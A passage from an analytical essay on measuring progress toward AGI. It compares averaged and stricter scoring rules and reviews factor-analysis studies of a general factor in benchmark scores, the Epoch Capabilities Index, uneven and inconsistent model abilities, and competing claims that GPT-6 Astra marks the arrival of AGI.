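| p = 0.5 | 49 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 15 | 39 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 9 |
| Coherence score | 23 | 36 |

Lowering the floor further makes little difference, since the coherence score never falls below about 22. Raising it makes a large difference, and a higher floor would be easy to defend. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest ability the tests could detect, but the scorecard awards only whole points, so it can't distinguish an ability of 0% from one of 1%. GPT-4's coherence score also rises with the higher floor, from about 7 to 12, so the models' ranking stays the same even though their percentages change.

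The measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories and is otherwise the same. With the 57% profile, that change raises the average from 57 to 60 and the coherence score from 23 to about 54. Such a large increase in the coherence score may be reasonable for work that depends on remembering earlier sessions, but not for a job that takes an afternoon. Strengths can compensate for weaknesses in some kinds of work and not in others, so a single rule for all work depends on an assumed mix of the two kinds.

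Fourati also cites psychological evidence that people's abilities correlate positively and that poor working memory can limit reasoning. The working memory evidence is relevant because it concerns how one ability affects another within a person. The correlations are less relevant because they describe differences between people, and because psychologists' usual total scores themselves let strengths offset weaknesses.

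Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely researchers divide the abilities. GPT-5 got 60% for hearing, with full marks for transcribing speech, most of the marks for its voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words. When Fourati combines those five skills with a weighted geometric mean, the score for hearing falls to about 1%. The score for reasoning falls from 70% to 19%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. But any ability will look close to zero under such a rule if researchers divide it into enough skills that one of them scores nothing.

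### Agreement with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, GPT-5 scored about 10% in one version and 18% in another. Fourati considers these scores much closer to the coherence score of 24% than to the average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems, close to its coherence score of 7%.

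This is weak evidence. One number is a percentage of puzzles solved, and the other summarises ten abilities, so there is no reason for them to be equal. With enough benchmarks, one can find a match for almost any number. Fourati's own paper lists 17 benchmark results for GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, and they range from 1% on one mathematics contest to 94% on another. GPT-5.1 scored 61.6% on a test of finding information in long documents, which would have matched the ordinary average quite well.

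The coherence score doesn't match the ARC-AGI-2 result for Gemini 3 Pro, another model in the same paper. Fourati calculates a coherence score of 67% for it from those 17 benchmarks, but it solved only 31.1% of ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. The match for GPT-5 also depends on the floor. A floor of 1% would move its coherence score to about 36%, twice its better ARC-AGI-2 result.

Scores on the puzzles have since risen sharply. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the organisation that runs the test, lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. For coherence scores to keep matching puzzle scores, these models would need coherence scores above 90%, which would require them to have no serious weakness in any of the ten abilities. A system with a zero in one ability and perfect scores in the other nine would have a coherence score of only about 38%, even if it solved every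 puzzle.

A better test would be to calculate coherence scores and averages for many systems, then see which better predicts how well they do on long jobs that need several abilities. If the coherence scores did, that would be a good reason to prefer them, whether or not the percentages matched.

### Ranking systems without a rule

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on most, so it ranks ahead without any rule for combining the scores. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

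The results on the 17 benchmarks in Fourati's paper include both kinds of pair. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17, so it ranks higher whatever the rule. Gemini 3 Pro also beat GPT-5.1 on 16 of them, often by a wide margin, but on a test of fixing software it scored 76.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 76.3%. Strictly, that difference of 0.1 percentage points leaves the two systems unranked, but in practice one would treat it as a tie.

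GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are harder to compare. GPT-5.1 was ahead on 13 benchmarks and Claude on four. These are their means across all 17:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 10.8 | 16.8 |

GPT-5.1 ranks above Claude on the ordinary average but below it on the stricter means. One sensible reason for the reversal is that GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%. That gap would matter to anyone who wanted a system to operate a computer.

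The other main reason is much less sensible. On the harder of the two mathematics contests, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude scored 1.6%. The harmonic mean depends on the sum of one divided by each score. That value differs by 0.375 between the two mathematics scores, but by only about 0.26 between the screen-use scores of 3.5% and 36.2%. A gap of 0.6 points in mathematics therefore counts for more than a gap of 32.7 points in using a screen. So a rule intended to expose serious weaknesses can depend mostly on tiny differences between two very poor results.

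Systems are easier to rank without a rule when their abilities are correlated. Suppose we pick two systems at random from a large population whose scores follow a normal distribution. If ten abilities are uncorrelated, the chance that one system is ahead on all ten is one in 512. If every pair correlates at 0.5, roughly as human abilities do, the chance is two in eleven. If the correlations were perfect, one system would always be ahead on everything.

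### When one number is enough

With perfect correlations, a profile would reduce to a single number. More precisely, this happens if there is some quantity, t, such that each ability depends only on t and always rises with it:

p(s) = (f₁(t), f₂(t), …, fₖ(t)), with every f increasing.

If a system that is better at one ability is always better at the others too, the profiles lie along a single line, possibly curved, through the space of abilities. This holds even if the abilities are unequal or rise at different speeds. An average, a minimum and a geometric mean would then all rank the systems in the same order. Researchers have to measure how close real AI systems come to this pattern.

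Even if all abilities rose in lockstep, people could still disagree about when AGI arrived. Suppose a developer's systems have two abilities that average 20 points today, and each rises by 10 points a year. The dates on which they reach 60 depend on how far apart they started:

| Gap between the abilities | The stronger ability reaches 60 | The average reaches 60 | Both abilities reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
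| 0 points | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| 20 points | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 40 points | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |

With an even profile, the three definitions give the same year. With a gap of 40 points, they give dates up to four years apart, even though the abilities rise in parallel and each year's system is better than the last by every rule. Parallel progress is enough to rank the systems, but the definitions give similar dates only if the profile is also fairly even or progress is fast. If both abilities rose by only 5 points a year, the same gap would spread the dates over eight years.

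The dates can be even further apart if one ability stops improving. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled while the minimum stayed at 0, so somebody forecasting AGI from the minimum would have seen no progress in those two years.

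## Whether AI systems show a general factor

To find out how closely AI abilities rise together, researchers treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. They collect each model's score on each benchmark, then apply factor analysis to the correlations between benchmarks, as psychologists do with people's test scores. The method needs only these scores, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

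Most of these studies have found a strong general factor, but they differ on how many smaller factors accompany it. The general factor in AI systems may have quite different causes from *g* in people.

### The first studies

In 2023 Ryan Burnell, Han Hao, Andrew Conway and José Hernández-Orallo analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But 29 models are very few for sorting 27 tasks into factors, and Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three-factor model fitted the 2023 data poorly.

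Ilić and Gignac then analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Models' scores on this factor correlated at about 0.6 with their number of parameters, the values set during training.

Ilić and Gignac called this factor achievement rather than intelligence. Psychologists use "achievement" for what someone has learned. The tests seemed to measure something like Cattell's crystallized ability, with little evidence of fluid reasoning. Achievement can be enough to meet a threshold based on paid work, because an employer may not care how a system learned to do a job. Other evidence is needed to show that a system meets a threshold for learning unfamiliar skills, or to predict from a profile how it will perform on new kinds of task.

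### Removing the effect of model size

Larger models tend to do better on everything, which could by itself make benchmarks correlate. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The correlations between scores on the sets ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64. To adjust for size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve for each set that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

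A simpler calculation shows why it fell by about that much. If two tests correlate at r, and size accounts for the same share of the variation in each, R², the correlation left after removing size is

(r − R²) / (1 − R²).

If scores on two tests correlate at 0.64 and model size explains 30% of the variation in each, the correlation after controlling for size is 0.49. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the questions.

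Kearns argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size. In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns built a statistical model that included size, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, Kearns's new model both included size and stretched out scores near the top and bottom of the scale. When Kearns stretched the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the stretching broke up the dominant factor. All three factors also rose with size, so they were probably correlated and may have had a general factor above them, as Thurstone's did.

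Even after Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation was about as high as it is in people. Size may also be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the correlations. If childhood nutrition turned out to cause half of the variation in human *g*, that would explain part of *g* without showing that it was an illusion.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 AI models from the same leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor model, with a general factor and a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the size of the AI model. Of the separate factors, only the one for a test of broad knowledge also rose substantially.

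Some abilities depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following factor but lower on a factor for reasoning about stories. The difference in story reasoning was much less stable than the difference in instruction following. If it is real, developers can improve one part of a profile while damaging another, and a total score may not show the change.

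Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's own. The two correlated at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by the general factor. A rule that gave special status to the top 1% would therefore have picked almost entirely different models depending on which score it used.

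Benchmark names were also an unreliable guide to abilities. Some of the more flexible structures still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. People who favour profiles therefore can't assume that a column called "reasoning" represents one distinct ability.

### Removing the time trend

Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the time trend, the tendency of newer models to be better at almost everything.

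Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers don't report every score and some benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across those 19, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% usually found in people.

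Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to score above it on the others.

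The 90% also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Krakauer added a harder test of general knowledge, only nine models had complete scores, and the first component's share was about 62%. That test correlated at only 0.04 with the programming test.

### The reported fall of the general factor

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using four of the benchmarks:

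| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the general factor was strongest when every company was training larger models in much the same way. It then weakened as companies specialised and released models that reason at length before answering.

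The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this because it rests on four models. Even if the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component's share would average about 60% with so few models. Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that the usual test for a second factor can't be applied to four models. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. On five benchmarks, it ended at 90%.

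The earlier fall has somewhat better support. On five benchmarks, the share dropped from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how companies built their models, since a period of a few months is too short for much of a time trend.

But the correlations would also fall if the models had become more alike in general ability. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 9 and a part specific to that benchmark with a variance of 1. Two benchmarks then correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. If the variance of the general part shrinks to 3, they correlate at 3/4, or 0.75, although no model has become more specialised. The second period includes Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, so the spread in general ability probably narrowed somewhat afterwards. Average scores also rose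 from 59% to 80%, which left the best models less room to score above the others.

Krakauer sees further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after the general factor is removed. The ten correlations average −0.24, and Krakauer interprets the seven negative ones as trade-offs, such as between knowledge and programming. However, an average close to this is almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, which leaves five remainders that add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

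The pattern around that average may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming. Models might be specialising in this way, though these 19 can't establish it. If they are, profiles will become more useful, and models will tend to meet rival thresholds for AGI at different times.

### One factor, or several?

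*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses newer data, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In one of these, judges compare models' answers to professional tasks.

Zhu set four hypotheses before collecting the data, one of them in two parts:

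| Hypothesis | Standard set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | It holds over 50% of the shared variation | Met, at 74.5% |
| The dominant factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of its variation | Met, at 50.5% |
| Removing the effect of date shrinks its share | A drop of at least 15 points | Missed, at 14.9 points |
| The four work benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor remains after removing date | Failed |
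| Several factors predict work scores better than one average | A clear gain overall and on most of the four | Met, with one important exception |

The near miss on the third standard matters less than the uncertainty about the size of the drop, which could plausibly have been anywhere from −5 to 33 points. The drop was 24.1 points when Zhu used one row per model instead of one per configuration. Zhu had also based the 15-point standard on a misreading of a result in Kearns's study, but kept the standard and reported the failure.

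To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Their average explained 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks. Three factors explained 81%, and the gain was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks. These results came from linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the single average did better than the three factors, though the tree methods were less accurate overall.

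A threshold on one general score would therefore capture most of the differences between these models, including on benchmarks that imitate work. The profile adds a little information, and probably more when a buyer is choosing between models released at about the same time. Zhu didn't hide all four work benchmarks at once, so the study can't show how well academic tests alone predict them.

The usual test finds only one factor, even though three predict better, because the first leaves so little variation for the others. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. If each benchmark contributes one unit of variation, Zhu's twelve benchmarks have 12 units. The first component took 9.53, which left 2.47 for the rest. To count, a second component had to reach 1.57, or 64% of what was left, and it reached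 only 0.91.

Parallel analysis supports the general factor in both studies, but it is poor at finding smaller factors beside such a large one. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, the first component accounted for 4.50 of the 5 units of variance. That left only 0.50, so a second factor could not have reached the 1.48 required to count.

The number of factors also depends on the sample and the rule. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks from the leaderboard that Zhu used, and found a single factor with 75% of the variation. Other studies found several:

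| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo | 29 | 27 | 3 | Parallel analysis |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | 8 | Factors larger than one average test, plus a target for total variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
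| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 4 | A criterion that weighs fit against complexity |

Random numbers produce only very small factors when there are thousands of models, so Kearns could detect factors that Zhu would have missed with 96 configurations. There are also more abilities to tell apart with Kearns's 44 tests than with Zhu's 12. Zhu's finding of one factor is therefore weak evidence against reporting a profile. Kearns's eight factors could still have a strong general factor above them.

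A general factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in scores can still leave large gaps between predicted and actual scores. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the factor accounts for 75% of their variation. Predictions from the factor will typically miss by about 10 points. Someone could easily use them to distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but they would be little help in choosing between two models whose scores differ by five points.

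### Why the factor may not be *g*

Most studies of people have no close equivalent to the time trend or the effect of size. AI models are also much less independent of one another than people are. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on their leaderboard are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Treating these as separate test-takers is like counting the members of a few large families as unrelated people.

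Even separately built models learn from much of the same text. A developer who adds more textbooks to the training data may improve a model's scores in science, history and law together, although each subject draws on different material. A general factor could arise this way without a single underlying reasoning ability, as in Thomson's theory of overlapping bonds.

Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and can train for all of them. A rich company can afford to work on programming, mathematics and science at once, while a poor one may fall behind in all three. The scores would then correlate because of the companies' budgets, even if training in one subject didn't improve performance in the others. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training copies of one model on different subjects and testing whether each copy also improves in subjects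 it didn't study.

The choice of tests matters too. Most popular benchmarks use text, and scores on them may not predict scores on image-based tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology, including an image version of Raven's pattern-completion test, which is closely related to *g* in people. The models' scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. With ten models, though, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

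The same study has stronger evidence that models handle images differently from people. In a spatial memory task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of boxes and 0.99 when it also had a description in words. For people, the format made no significant difference. A battery of mostly text tasks would not reveal this weakness, so a high general score on it is weak evidence that a model can work from pictures.

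Creative tasks also produce a strong factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a test of reasoning by analogy. They conclude that it isn't just fluid reasoning, which is reasonable, but it could still be the general factor found in ordinary benchmarks. Correlating the two factors would be a better test of whether they differ, much as Johnson and colleagues compared separate test batteries for human *g*.

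### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it to compare models, including those released too far apart for one benchmark to suit both. If a test is hard enough that the newer model doesn't get nearly everything right, the older model may fail every question.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is

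1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all its scores, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as scores from other models link those tests.

The formula assumes that capability has one dimension, but it doesn't assume that models are equally good at everything. Here are two invented benchmarks, both with a steepness of 0.1:

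| Model's index score | Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 170) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 95% | 27% |

These models differ in only one way, yet each does very well on one benchmark and badly on the other. If people found the two benchmarks equally hard, all three profiles would be jagged by human standards. As with abilities that rise together, one number could rank the models, but the date of AGI could still depend on the threshold chosen.

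Epoch AI justifies the single dimension by pointing to how strongly benchmark scores correlate. Its *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics (0.79), than for those in different categories (0.68). Its *benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that some of these correlations are high because the models came out years apart.

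In November 2026 Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, the highest so far, and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Scores can shift as Epoch adds results, which may be why its score for the earlier GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169.

Epoch's own work also shows some of what the index misses. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate versions for two subjects:

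| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra ranks first on the overall index, but a company that wanted help with software would have had reason to choose Fable. This difference fits a pattern in older data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the general dimension from the scores on 39 benchmarks and named the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A blog post also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a model high in Claudiness as good at code and bad at everything else. These strengths and weaknesses are relative to the model's general level, so a very capable model can be high in Claudiness and still beat most others at mathematics.

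Distances on the scale are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch's formula makes the curves S-shaped. Differently shaped curves could stretch one part of the scale while keeping every model in the same order and fitting the scores equally well. The scores therefore support the order of the models much better than they support a claim that one of them is "halfway to AGI".

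An index also can't measure an ability that its benchmarks leave out. Factor analysis wouldn't detect an ability that every model lacks, such as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

Epoch has tested the models that lead the index on some of its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest that benchmarks can overstate ability at real work because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two newer models at the top of the index, and neither met the standard for an employee.

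## Uneven abilities and the case of GPT-6 Astra

A model at the top of a general index can still fail at things most people find easy. Such a profile is jagged by human standards. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

Whether abilities look jagged depends on using humans as the standard. Compared with a pocket calculator, people have jagged abilities, since they can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but few can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads.

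### From Moravec to the "jagged frontier"

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it feels hard. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

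The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers chose another task to be outside GPT-4's abilities, in which consultants had to notice details in interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but users still have no easy way to tell whether a task is within a model's abilities.

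### Uneven or unreliable

People also call a system jagged when it is inconsistent at a single ability. This fault differs from being good at one ability and bad at another, and it needs a different remedy.

A profile that recorded only average accuracy would give the same score to two systems that fail in different ways. Suppose a predictable system and an erratic one each process 80% of a firm's invoices correctly. The predictable system reads every printed invoice and fails on every handwritten one, and a fifth of the invoices are handwritten. The erratic system fails on a random fifth. The firm could give the handwritten invoices to a clerk and trust the predictable system with the rest, but with the erratic system, the clerk would have to check everything. However, if the erratic system's errors were independent from run to run, running it three times and taking the majority answer would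 raise its accuracy to about 90%, while repetition wouldn't help the predictable system.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency. Their exam has 544 simple questions in 136 groups, each containing four versions of much the same problem. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions in a group four times.

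| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed 16 times. If each of GPT-6 Astra's answers had an independent 96.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only about 59% of the time. It did much better because its errors clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

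A model that failed one version of a problem was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they did well on the other three. This makes it hard to describe a system with ten scores, or even a hundred, because a model can solve one question and fail another that seems to need the same ability.

About 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

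People were least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the models averaged 98% on the former and 83% on the latter. The people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the scores, but that order is what Moravec would have expected.

The exam doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they were given from the final set, a lower score than the best models got on one try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and dropped those that fewer than three out of four people solved. They didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to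 compare with the 86%.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now". He didn't know whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would mark the change, but he thought OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with one of them.

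He was more definite at the launch. Fried reports that when asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

吴 separates the claim that Astra is an AGI from the claim that an AGI era has begun. Readers can ask anyone who calls Astra an AGI for a definition and test results. The claim about an era is much more open to interpretation, and an era could begin before any single system qualified as an AGI.

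Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was Huang's second such declaration that year. In 2024 he had given a definition when he predicted that AI might pass almost every exam designed for people within five years. This time the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports.

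### Astra's scores

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed for AGI. Here are four of those results beside the scores of OpenAI's previous leading model, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
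| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra can rival or beat people when the rules are clear and a computer can check the answer, but still often fails when the work is long and its goals are vague. That may well be right, but these numbers aren't enough to show it, because they come without human scores. AutomationBench may be a harder test than FrontierMath for a system like Astra. If experienced office workers scored 35% on it, Astra's 41.4% would be a strength. The OSWorld figure also includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work offline, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks.

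The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as its predecessor, even though the model's particular abilities had changed. Astra's hallucination rate on a test of knowledge fell from 92% to 51%, and it improved at long knowledge-work tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it got worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts.

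### Which definitions does Astra meet?

Astra's standing depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition or test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Can take on an open-ended range of tasks through language (Blaise Agüera y Arcas) | Met, as it was by models in 2023 |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
| Learns from far less reading than a person does (Joscha Bach) | Not met |
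| Can do at least eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Miles Brundage) | Not met, according to Marcus |
| Can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Met in one kind of game, with OpenAI's adapter |
| Matches people across a full list of cognitive abilities | Not tested as a whole |
| Passes Turing's imitation game | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet. They are talking about much the same technology, so no test result is likely to settle their disagreement.

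There is little evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and most of it suggests that it doesn't. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) concludes that the public results don't show the model outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In Epoch AI's trial, even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard expected of an employee.

AGI Society notes that Astra had not been tested directly on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

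### A bet on ten tasks

The ten-task test comes from a December 2024 bet between Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI methods, and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that AI systems able to do eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

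Ordinary adults could do four of the tasks:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours

Two of the tasks, writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require an expert. The last four would challenge the most capable people alive: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

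The bet combines a profile with a threshold, and its scoring rule has some odd effects. A system can fail any two of the ten tasks and still pass, so it must succeed at two or more of the last four. An adult who could do only the four ordinary tasks would fail with four out of ten, but a system could pass without being able to follow a film or learn a new game. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. But Marcus and Brundage call success strong evidence for generality and don't say that every general system must succeed, so their test is much better for confirming AGI than for ruling it out.

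Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of the criteria, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. A stronger internal OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and verified it. But the bet requires a system to translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra also didn't solve the problem itself, and as AGI Society points out, abilities shown by several systems together aren't necessarily Astra's.

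### The model or the whole system?

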